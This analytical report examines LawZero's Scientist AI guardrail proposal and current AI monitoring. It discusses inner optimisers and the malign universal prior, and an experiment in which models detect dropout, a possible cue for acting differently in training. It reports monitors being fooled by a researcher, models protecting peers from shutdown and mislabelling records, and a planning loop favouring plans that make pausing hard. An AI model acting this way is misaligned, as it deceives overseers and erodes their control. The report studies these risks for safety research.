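In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a different way training can go wrong. Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may work by searching for outputs that meet some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, while Bengio and colleagues call it an inner optimiser. It can score well even if its standard differs from the developers' objective, as long as the two lead to similar outputs during training.

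A good predictor probably needs to do some searching. To forecast a chess grandmaster's next move, a network has to work out which moves are strong. This search doesn't give the network a goal of its own, because it serves a prediction about the player. Raymond D worries that this kind of knowledge could "jump the gap", so that a model trained to predict deceptive agents applies the pattern to itself. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, another critique on LessWrong, similarly warns that training on human data produces a model that can play a malicious character. Contextualization should make this less likely, though the network would still contain a model of the character.

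The inner goal could also be accuracy. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit the data equally well, Scientist AI will average them without seeking an experiment to decide between them. A system that pursued accuracy as a goal would have a reason to get the experiment done, obtain more computing power and make the world more predictable. It could do none of this while training on a fixed dataset, so its answers could be identical to those of a system without the goal.

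Removing rewards for outcomes makes inner goals less likely. Suppose two networks are equally accurate on the dataset, but one would steer events after its release. LawZero's rule gives both the same score, so training does not reward steering, and the parts of the network that support it take up capacity that could have improved its predictions. But training also does not directly penalize a tendency to steer that arose by accident.

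*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that developers have a much better chance of getting a network to adopt prediction as its objective than most other goals, because prediction is simple to specify. That is an advantage over trying to instil human values. However, "give the posterior probability" and "keep prediction errors low" are both simple objectives, and the second becomes dangerous once a system can influence the events it predicts.

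### How much does the training method matter?

A commenter on the LessWrong post by Bengio and colleagues defended the proposal by placing training methods on a spectrum. At one end is a system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years. Reinforcement learning for today's language models is many steps down from that, and a predictor scored directly on its answers is at the other end. The commenter accepted that training such a predictor could produce an agent by accident, but saw no reason to think this was as likely as with the system trained on share price.

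Raymond D agreed about the spectrum and called the direction promising, but expected nearly all the proposed protections to fail against superhuman capabilities. Another participant pointed out a possible offsetting effect. If non-agentic training needs much more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might make accidental agency more likely. The participant didn't know how to calculate the net effect, and left open whether anyone could do so without experiments.

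They also disagreed about what makes a system an agent. Raymond D observed that an AI that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone relabels its ratings as moves. A reply in the thread proposed a better distinction, that an agent's outputs, unlike an oracle's, depend on what people will do with them. If White announced that she would always play the lowest-rated move, an honest rater would keep its ratings the same, while a system trying to make White win would reverse them.

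Researchers could try a version of this on the Predictor by asking about past events, which no answer can change, and varying the query's description of how people will use the result. Probabilities that moved for no good reason would be a warning sign. Passing would be weaker evidence, because a system with a hidden goal might recognise the test.

Bengio uses the board game Go to illustrate his claim that goal-directed predictors are too rare for training to find by chance. If one move in 100 is good and a player has to make about 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He measures agency by the number of bits needed to specify such a success, about 664 here.

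Like the chatbot calculation, this treats every success as a separate piece of luck, but a Go program produces all its good moves from one set of instructions. By Bengio's measure, winning a million such games would take 664 million bits, yet a program of perhaps ten million bits could win them all against weak opponents. An inner optimiser would have the same advantage, because one goal and one search method could coordinate thousands of answers. Bengio and colleagues respond with their general claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but nobody can yet measure how rare they are.

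The design adds two obstacles. First, the Predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next, so it can't store a plan. This protection is limited because the scaffold can include a log of earlier queries in the context, and a network can work out the same plan afresh each time. Second, the Explainer requires the system to give its reasoning as explicit causal statements, which Fornasiere and colleagues expect will make goals harder to hide. But a goal that worked only by shifting a few probabilities would never have to appear as a statement. Bengio and colleagues' remaining concern is such a case, in which an optimiser inside the network gives coherent explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety.

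### When several theories fit the data

Raymond D raised another possibility. Several models of the world might fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a superintelligent system could choose between them without anyone noticing. It would not have to make inaccurate predictions about anything people can check.

A perfect Predictor has no such choice, because it has to average the theories by their posterior weights. Suppose two theories deserve equal weight, and one gives an action a 10% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The correct answer is 5%. An imperfect Predictor that put 95% of the weight on the harmless theory would answer 0.5%, and if its other answers were consistent with that, consistency tests wouldn't detect the error. To detect it, researchers would need to know how much weight each theory deserved, which they can't calculate for a full-scale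 system.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what, which is a reason to expect many such ties. If people who take a drug are sicker than average, the drug may be making them ill, or they may be taking it because they are ill. Observing more patients in the same way wouldn't show which is true.

This objection is too strong, because a system that runs no experiments can still read about other people's. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so anyone who reads the results can learn about the drug's effects. A commenter on the critique added that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. The critique's author replied that such a system would only be indexing human knowledge. That is a fair concern about LawZero's hopes of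 new discoveries. For safety, it matters more that the Predictor remains uncertain about questions nobody has tested, as an honest predictor should.

### Theories that contain manipulators

Some theories that fit the data will include people or AI systems trying to deceive whoever reads it. This is usually an advantage. If the posterior gives a 20% chance that a company faked its safety trials, the estimated risk of its drug goes up, and the guardrail becomes more cautious. Bengio and colleagues write that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being such an agent itself.

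Asking a predictor for text is more dangerous than asking it whether a claim is true. Suppose a user asks for the research paper most likely to win a prize in 2035. If AI systems write most papers by then, an accurate prediction would be what one of them would write, including any passage designed to manipulate readers. LawZero would avoid much of this problem by asking whether claims are true. The predicted paper would count only as a "communication act", meaning something an author would write, whether or not it is true.

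Christiano has also described a stranger problem, known as the malign universal prior, which could affect factual questions too. A universal prior covers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some short programs describe entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of them.
2. Those beings might work out that somebody elsewhere is making important decisions with a universal prior.
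3. They could arrange for part of their universe to produce data exactly like ours, up to the point where a false prediction would benefit them.
4. A theory that our data come from those beings would then fit everything observed so far, and it might be shorter than the correct theory.

The correct theory has to describe the laws of our universe and specify where in it our data are found. Nobody knows the real lengths of the two theories, but suppose the correct one takes 1,000 bits and the manipulative one takes 990. Each bit fewer doubles a theory's weight, so the manipulative theory starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the correct one. Past data can't change that ratio, because both theories predict them equally well. If there are no other theories, the manipulative one has a posterior probability of 99.9%. If it were 10 bits longer than the correct theory, its probability would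 be 0.1%.

Suppose the correct theory assigns an action a 60% chance of causing harm and the manipulative one assigns it a 0% chance. The posterior estimate is about 0.06% in the first case and 59.9% in the second. A Predictor that answered 0.06% would have no hidden goal and would be honest in LawZero's sense, because it would report the posterior exactly.

Bengio and colleagues offer two replies to the general worry about a malicious agent in the posterior. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. The posterior would also predict harm from the agent, which would make the guardrail more cautious. Both replies are convincing for deceivers who live in our world, but they are much weaker against Christiano's beings, who control what their theory predicts. Those beings could make it predict no harm, and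 perhaps also make it treat the statement "someone is manipulating these data" as false.

The design also requires every future event to follow a mechanism that operated in the past. This might help, because a theory can't add a new rule that starts on the day of the deception. But a mechanism that produces false predictions only when the stakes are high could have existed all along without yet being triggered.

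The cautious method that Bengio's team studied in 2024 would protect better than an average. It uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory with enough weight. With α set at 0.05%, it would keep the correct theory in this example, even at a probability of 0.1%, and the guardrail would use the 60% estimate. But manipulators who wanted to stop an action could exploit the same method by predicting a disaster.

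A neural network of any realistic size can't simulate universes, so it would probably give such theories almost no weight. The worry is therefore remote for LawZero's first guardrails. It is harder to dismiss in the long-term case, because the 2025 paper argues that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power as its answers approach the posterior. If the posterior were malign, approaching it would make the system more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior, and their example is one that favours short descriptions, the kind Christiano's argument is about.

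## What has been built and tested so far?

LawZero has not published a working Scientist AI, so nobody can check these concerns against one. It has published a design, a mathematical argument and one experiment, which tested other organisations' language models. It has not reported testing a Scientist AI guardrail on a real agent.

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed three works: the 2025 paper that set out the proposal, the non-technical overview from March, and the experiment. The July safety paper and Oberman's follow-up are mathematical. The table shows how far LawZero had progressed on each part of the design.

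| Part | Published | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualization | Requirements and examples | A finished algorithm and a rewritten dataset |
| Predictor | A training target and rules for training | A trained model |
| Explainer | A description, and earlier work on related methods | A version that works with a Predictor |
| Guardrail | A decision rule | A test on real agents |

The closest thing to a guardrail test is the 2024 experiment with a simulated slot machine, which predates LawZero and didn't use a neural network. LawZero also hasn't reported results from the test that could refute its claim that dangerous Predictors are rare.

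LawZero illustrates the current guardrail with a hypothetical user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the scaffold returns "no prediction". LawZero made up both figures to explain the design, so they aren't evidence of how well the guardrail would work.

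LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant names Claude and Gemini among the systems that Scientist AI would check, but doesn't say what LawZero will demonstrate or what would count as success. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the project won't take a decade because its design is close to current AI designs and can reuse their tools. LawZero still seems to have much of the training left to do. When NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026, LawZero (2026) said they would be essential to training and evaluating core components at scale.

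### Can a model detect changes to its own activations?

LawZero's one experiment is about a possible weakness in safety tests. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether a language model can report that someone has interfered with its internal calculations. The April version covered four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and a later version covers eight, the largest with 36 billion. All are ordinary open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so the results are not direct evidence about a Predictor.

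Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. The researchers disturbed them in two ways. Dropout, or masking, sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. With a dropout rate of 50%, the activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 might become 4, 0, 12 and 0. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each activation, so the same four activations might become 2.3, 3.9, 5.6 and 8.1.

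Neither disturbance pushes the activations in a consistent direction, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of earlier work on steering. Steering adds a pattern of activations that represents a concept. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven open models to report whether they had been steered and with which concept. But steering a model toward "ocean" also makes it more likely to write about the sea, so it may name the right concept without detecting the steering. Random disturbances don't represent a concept, so they avoid this problem.

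The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia, disturbed the model's activations for one of them at every layer, and asked the model a question with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They counted the model's most likely next word as its answer and ran at least 1,000 trials for each result.

In the easiest task, the models had to identify which of two sentences had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

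A model could do well at this task just by choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. As a control, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the correct answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would have scored 50%. Every model scored at least 95% over a range of disturbance strengths at which it could also locate the disturbance. For Qwen3-32B, that range was 18% to 54% dropout. For most models, the researchers also ruled out that they were picking whichever sentence was less probable as text.

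Olmo3.1-32B's developers released copies of the model from each stage of its training, so the team could see when the ability appeared. The model was already better than chance after pretraining, and every later version was right more than 95% of the time. The ability therefore does not depend on reinforcement learning or on training a model to talk about itself.

### Detecting a disturbance and naming it

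In a harder version, the models received only one sentence and had to say whether it had been disturbed. No model answered "yes" to more than 12.6% of the undisturbed sentences. At the highest strengths of dropout and noise, most models answered "yes" to at least 66% of the sentences with dropout and 95.9% of those with noise. Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did worse.

The disturbances did not make the models agreeable enough to explain the results. When the researchers checked by asking questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, no model wrongly answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time.

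The hardest task was naming the disturbance without any examples. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became steadily more accurate as either disturbance grew stronger. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B was right.

| Disturbance | Lowest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |

Qwen3-32B called almost everything dropout. Its accuracy, averaged across the two rows, was 50.1% at the lowest strength and about 57% at the highest, only slightly better than guessing. The model did much better when the choices were "masking" and "jitter", which mean roughly the same as dropout and noise but were favoured about equally by the model. It then identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time. The researchers also tried 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and found no similar pattern. This suggests the model connects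 the disturbances with the meanings of the words.

Finally, the researchers gave the models up to nine pairs of labelled examples before asking them to name a new disturbance. Most models improved, and three averaged more than 75% accuracy, but Llama3.1-8B stayed near chance. The researchers then swapped the labels, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". In the April version, Fornasiere and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B was up to 21 percentage points more accurate after one correctly labelled pair than after one swapped pair. If the labels had meant nothing to the model beforehand, both sets should have been about equally easy to learn.

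### A possible sign of training

Developers have traditionally used dropout only during training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few connections. A model that could detect dropout might therefore be able to tell training from real use.

Fornasiere and colleagues call this training awareness, and point out that a model could have a reason to act on it. If a model would otherwise give a different answer from the one its developers reward, it could give the rewarded answer during training to avoid being changed, then give its own answer once it is in use. Developers often try to prevent this by making test questions look like real ones. That wouldn't hide dropout, because the signal comes from the activations and doesn't depend on the prompt.

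The experiment is far from showing that models do this. No model used the signal to change its behaviour, and none had encountered dropout or noise in training, according to their technical manuals. Many developers have stopped using dropout, although Microsoft trained a large model with it in 2026. In April, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the signal was relatively easy to remove in practice. For example, a developer could train without dropout or keep it on during tests.

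The evidence that models can recognise training by other means is stronger. The later version of the study cites Anthropic's finding that its recent models can tell training data from what they encounter in use. Anthropic also found that one model showed awareness of a grader in most long coding sessions early in its reinforcement learning. These findings and the o3 experiments support Bengio's view that good test results can mislead, but they don't show that a Predictor would be more trustworthy. LawZero could run the same experiment on its first Predictor to see whether its probabilities change when it detects signs of training.

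### The monitors companies use now

Scientist AI would have to improve on methods that companies already use, often in combination.

| Method | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as monitor | An agent's messages and actions | It may share the agent's faults or be fooled |
| Trained classifier | Usually a single request or answer | It may not recognise new kinds of harm |
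| Reading written reasoning | The steps an agent writes before acting | Training can change what the agent writes |
| Probe | The agent's activations | It needs labelled examples and access to the network |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several such safeguards. Automated monitors review records of what agents did inside the company, and other classifiers can block an action before it happens. Reviewing records afterward allows more time for analysis but can't prevent an irreversible action. The Scientist AI guardrail is also meant to block actions before they happen.

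According to a blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the text that Anthropic's agents process passes through a language-model monitor at some point. A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to human researchers. Coverage is incomplete, and there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. Anthropic described these only in the unredacted report.

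According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026 trying to defeat its monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. AI agents usually have to plan in writing that monitors can read, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

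This makes written reasoning valuable, at least while it remains informative. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave investigators access to their models' raw reasoning. But thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed written reasoning to grading pressure, which could make the reasoning less informative.

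Trained classifiers take less compute to run, but their accuracy varies widely. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on requests that might break safety policies. The table gives results for three versions of Meta's LlamaGuard on a legal policy.

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 1 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 46.8% | 44.6% |

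LlamaGuard 2 caught most of the harmful requests only because it flagged nearly everything, and it flagged harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. These are old, small classifiers, and a legal policy may be very different from what they were designed to enforce. The newest monitors are probably much better. But LawZero's results could be just as misleading if it reported only how many harmful actions its guardrail stops.

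A probe is usually a very small classifier trained on a model's activations. It doesn't rely on what the agent writes, so in principle it could reveal something the agent leaves out. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could easily distinguish dropout from noise, even in models that can't name them. Reliable labelled examples are much harder to find for a motive such as hiding evidence. LawZero also couldn't attach a probe to another company's agent without access to the agent's network, whereas LawZero's guardrail would need only the agent's history and proposed actions.

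### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the unredacted report also led them to think monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

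The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, which didn't affect their conclusions.

This is good evidence that better monitoring is needed, and the need will grow as agents improve if their limited capabilities are now the main thing preventing harm. It doesn't show whether Scientist AI can provide that monitoring. Anthropic could also fix several known problems, such as incomplete coverage, with its existing monitors. A Predictor would have the same coverage problem if it were given only half of what agents did.

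### Are today's monitors dishonest?

LawZero's main argument for replacing language-model monitors is that the monitors may themselves deceive. Bengio compares such a monitor to a corruptible prison guard. He told 80,000 Hours that models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He thinks models more likely learned this "peer-preservation" from human writing than from reinforcement learning, because protecting another system doesn't obviously help a model earn reward. A monitor that behaved this way might hide another agent's misconduct.

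The most direct support comes from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who found frontier models mislabelling records of conversations in experimental scenarios to influence later events. Labelling records is much of what a monitor does, so this shows that a model can judge dishonestly when it has a stake in the result. As with the blackmail test, it is hard to know how often a contrived scenario reflects ordinary use.

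Anthropic's search for its own security incidents provides contrary evidence. The first search covered about 141,000 records but missed others in which a model had internet access. In a later, wider search, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million records, about 2% of the total, for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reports that this process found all four known incidents again, so Claude did not cover up for other Claude models in those cases.

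Four cases are too few to show that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). No one knows how many incidents the first scan missed, either. But the result counts against the idea that models routinely protect one another.

The fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence far better than the copy that was attacking real systems. A model's judgement may therefore depend heavily on whether it has a task to finish. If so, companies could get much of the benefit LawZero promises by using a separate copy that has no part in the agent's task.

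The known failures of real monitoring came from gaps in coverage and from people getting past the monitors. Nobody has shown that a monitor in use at a company deliberately hid an agent's misconduct. This is weak reassurance, because a successful cover-up would be hard to find, but LawZero's claim currently describes a possible failure rather than a common one. Scientist AI would also have to handle gaps in coverage and clever attacks, which honesty alone would not solve.

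### A fair test of the guardrail

To show that its guardrail is better, LawZero would need to compare it with existing monitors on the same agents and harms. An outside group could collect several thousand proposed actions, run them in isolated copies of real systems, and record which ones caused harm. Each guardrail would receive the same history and have to decide, before the action ran, whether to block it. Its developers would not see which actions had caused harm until afterwards.

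The comparison has to count both missed harms and false alarms, because any guardrail can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose the test contained 1,000 harmful actions and 100,000 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| Guardrail | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 50 | 5,000 |
| Language model, usual threshold | 100 | 1,000 |
| Language model, stricter threshold | 40 | 5,000 |

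When each guardrail blocks 5,000 harmless actions, the language model misses fewer harmful ones than Scientist AI does, even though the first two rows make Scientist AI look safer. The researchers would therefore have to try many thresholds for each guardrail and compare the two guardrails at the same rate of false alarms.

The amount of computing matters for a similar reason. If the Explainer's slow route called the Predictor 20 times for each action, the language model should also get 20 attempts, and the researchers could average its verdicts. Existing monitors can also reduce computing by working in stages. Anthropic's first scan passed only about 2% of its records to Claude. If such a scan used 1% of the computing needed for Claude to read everything, the two stages together would use about 3%. Researchers should compare Scientist AI with that arrangement as well as with a single large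 monitor that checks every action.

The test should also include an ordinary language model of the same size as the Predictor, trained on the same text. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether an advantage came from contextualization and the new training objective or from a larger network. LawZero plans to compare small models, which could provide evidence on this question before a full guardrail exists.

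To test for dishonesty, the researchers could also present the same harmful action twice, first without stated consequences and then with a note that a "harmful" verdict would shut the agent down permanently. The correct answer is the same both times. If the language model missed 10% of the harms without the note and 30% with it, while the Predictor missed 10% both times, that would be strong evidence for LawZero's central claim. If neither miss rate changed, the case for replacing current monitors would have to rest on accuracy or cost. The researchers should also let the agents revise and resubmit blocked actions.

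The size of the test limits what it can prove. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 430 harmful actions per guardrail to distinguish one that misses 5% of them from one that misses 10%, or fewer if both guardrails judge the same actions and tend to miss the same ones. That is achievable, but checking very small probabilities is harder. To tell whether actions that the Predictor rates at 0.1% cause harm 0.2% of the time, researchers would need about 10,000 actions with that rating. For a catastrophe rated at one in a million, they would need about ten million.

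## Could companies use it, and would it stay safe inside an agent?

A guardrail that won such a comparison would still need customers, and most AI customers want systems that act. AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, someone who has to be in Ottawa by noon would find an AI that books a train ticket much more useful than one that gives a well-calibrated forecast of delays.

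LawZero plans to start with a guardrail for other companies' agents and later build its own agent around the Predictor. That agent would use predictions to choose actions, which the published safety argument doesn't cover.

### Why agents tend to beat tools

In AI safety, a tool is a system that works out an answer and leaves the action to a person. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. An agent does the same calculation and then acts on the result.

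The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will surpass tools in both usefulness and intelligence. People slow a system down. If a person's approval takes half the time of every trade, a trading firm can at most double its speed by improving everything else. People may also stop improving the results. In a form of chess that paired people with programs, the human partners at first improved the programs' play, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. A reader commenting on Wiblin's summary of the interview with Bengio gives a military example in which one army asks its AI system where to aim and the other lets its system fire.

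The argument about intelligence is less obvious: an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within one part in 1,000. With doses picked at random, it needs roughly 1,000 test results. If it picks each dose itself, it can halve the remaining range with each test and needs about ten. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also act as a tool by just answering questions, so it should never do worse than one, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

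Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win commercially, but the industry's turn to agents so far supports Gwern's forecast. Gwern's argument about intelligence seems less damaging to Scientist AI. Many of the "actions" Gwern counts happen inside the network or its training program, such as concentrating on part of the input, computing for longer on a hard question or picking the most informative examples from a dataset. LawZero's training rule allows these as long as they depend only on the fixed data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor could also learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next.

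The Predictor would lose the ability to choose its next experiment and learn from it straight away, so it could learn only from experiments that others had chosen. Bengio would later give the job of choosing experiments to an agent, which would look for those expected to reduce uncertainty most and skip any the guardrail flagged as harmful.

Bengio also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models of the same size, because a model that learns causes should handle new circumstances better. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies were focused on small improvements to their current methods. Settling the disagreement will require a trained model.

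### The roadmap

In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio said the first release would be the software for contextualizing data. Engineers would decide which whole databases count as verified rather than check individual statements. A guardrail would come next, either a small one or one made by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it further for a short time. He hopes companies will add the guardrail to their existing monitors, which would allow time to develop the agent. He said the agent might take "more years than months".

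Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president, told Patriquin that LawZero might build its methods into the products of companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models. She also did not rule out a new model to rival ChatGPT and Claude.

Bengio's agent would start with the Predictor's estimate of how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and also meet a safety goal. In Lu and Bengio's description, the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor estimates their benefits and harms. The goal would be written in code or text that people can read, unlike the implicit goals in today's agents, which worry Bengio.

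### A simple planning loop

Suppose a hospital wants to cut its waiting list for scans from 400 people to below 300 by the end of the month. A basic agent could work like this:

1. A language model proposes plans.
2. The Predictor estimates each plan's chance of reaching the target and its chance of causing harm.
3. The guardrail removes plans that add too much risk.
4. The scaffold carries out the remaining plan with the highest chance of success.
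5. The scaffold records what happened and starts again.

The harm in this example is a serious illness going undiagnosed. The chance of that is 1% if the agent does nothing, and the guardrail blocks any plan that would at least double the odds. All the figures are invented.

| Plan | Chance of reaching the target | Estimated harm | True harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add evening appointments | 60% | 1.0% | 1.0% | Allows |
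| Send patients to another hospital | 70% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Allows |
| Remove anyone who ignores a text message | 95% | 6% | 6% | Blocks |
| Relabel unclear referrals "awaiting information" | 93% | 1.5% | 10% | Allows |

The scaffold relabels the referrals, which takes people off the official list without scanning anybody. The Predictor underestimates the harm because few records describe what happens to such patients.

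Up to step 3, the system only makes and filters forecasts. Optimisation begins at step 4, with the instruction to take the highest number. If the scaffold stopped after showing the table to a manager, it would be Karnofsky's tool, and the manager might notice that relabelling helps nobody. An auditor can read and approve the step 4 instruction but can't tell from it which plan will be chosen.

Such errors matter more as the system considers more plans. If one plan in 1,000 is a harmful shortcut that the guardrail misses, a loop that considers 5,000 plans has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and shortcuts often score well because they skip the difficult part of the task. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated chance of success also leads to overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true 50% chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard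 deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 66%, so the hospital will overestimate that plan's chance of success by about 16 percentage points.

The loop can also bring back the instrumental goals that LawZero wants to avoid. Suppose one version of a plan lets staff pause the software and another makes pausing difficult. The Predictor's honest estimate of the chance of reaching the target is 70% for the first and 80% for the second, since a paused agent gets less done. Step 4 selects the second only because its probability is higher, even though nothing in the Predictor favours survival. *Tools want to become agents* makes a related point about planning software. The best plan makes good use of the software owner's resources, and one of the most effective is the AI system itself, so a highly ranked plan may give the system more access or more to do.

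The guardrail could block both kinds of plan if people had defined harm to include any loss of human control. It would also have to recognise that loss even under another description, such as "preventing interruptions to the booking service".

### Why the proof doesn't carry over

The July 2026 theorem is useful only if dangerous Predictors are rare. The argument that they are rare is that serious harm requires many errors that happen to fit together. A planning loop weakens this argument because it searches for the errors that lead to such harm. A Predictor that is harmless when answering questions could therefore be dangerous inside the loop.

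Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agents built on the Predictor as future work. They require the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria. They intend this rule to be enough for the paper's analysis, but leave open what more capable kinds of agency would require.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could apply to an agent, making it exponentially unlikely to achieve a "challenging and harmful" goal. A goal is challenging in this sense if an untrained network could achieve it only by extraordinary luck. An agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, so he would use one network for both and train the part that picks actions to avoid areas where the harm estimates are uncertain.

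This should help with errors the network can recognise as uncertain. Sharing a network may make other errors worse, because a single false belief, such as "a relabelled patient still gets a scan", can make a plan look both effective and safe. The training rule is also harder to apply to an agent. LawZero can forbid any preference among outcomes when it trains a Predictor, but an agent is useful only if it prefers actions that achieve the user's goal. To avoid this conflict, Bengio would have the agent learn from recorded actions and their results, without reinforcement learning.

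The scaffold could also search less hard. If it chose among the three permitted plans in proportion to their estimated success, it would relabel the referrals 42% of the time instead of every time. It would also pick the weakest plan 27% of the time, which a hospital comparing products would notice.

The theorem also covers only one Predictor. Suppose a second hospital runs the same software. Each hospital's agent might correctly judge that sending patients to the other hospital is safe, given how that hospital normally behaves. But if both do so in the same week, patients could go back and forth without getting a scan. Copies of one Predictor would also share its blind spots, so using one copy to check another would add little protection. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the safety properties hold when several Predictors interact.

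### Does the guardrail have to be as capable as the agent?

Bengio has said that a guardrail could use less computing power than the agent it checks. One argument for this is that judging a plan is often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. Similarly, an agent may have to try thousands of plans, while the guardrail has to judge only the one the agent proposes.

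The comparison works best when a correct answer is easy to confirm, and harmlessness usually is hard to confirm. If an agent hides a security flaw in 100,000 lines of code, judging whether the code is safe may be harder than hiding the flaw, because the guardrail has to check all the code for a flaw that could be anywhere.

A guardrail has the advantage that it can block any action it can't reliably assess. Suppose it can assess 95% of the actions today's agent proposes but only 60% of those next year's agent proposes. If it can detect which actions are beyond its ability, it will block the other 40%, and the customer will lose useful work before the gap in ability causes harm. The customer would then be tempted to loosen the threshold for blocking. If the guardrail can't detect which actions are beyond its ability, the gap is dangerous immediately.

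Bengio accepts that the agent would need a network and computing budget close to those of the best existing models, which he said "my little nonprofit" could not afford. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin he expected around 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. The Canadian and German commitment is worth a little over US$200 million. Wiblin put the leading companies' combined spending on infrastructure and training at hundreds of billions of dollars, and even $200 billion a year would be nearly 1,000 times the whole public commitment.

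LawZero is therefore relying on a demonstration, which Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough to fund. If small or fine-tuned models became more honest without losing ability, companies or governments might pay for a full-size version. His team has already had trouble measuring ability, because most of the open models it examined seem to have learned the standard tests, and their scores fall after almost any further training. To account for this, LawZero could give a second copy of each model the same amount of ordinary training and compare the two copies on new questions.

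### Why would a company accept an outside check?

BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* pointed out when LawZero launched that the project can succeed only if AI companies and their customers use it. Bengio expects early customers in areas such as banking and the armed forces, where a single reckless action can do serious damage. Elsewhere, whether companies use it may depend on who has to pay for the damage an agent causes.

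Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents complete a million tasks a year and earn $1 on each. Ten of those tasks go badly wrong, and each causes $50,000 of damage. A guardrail would prevent eight of these incidents, but it would add 20 cents in computing costs to every task and wrongly block 2% of the useful work.

| | Company pays for all the damage | Company pays for 10% of it |
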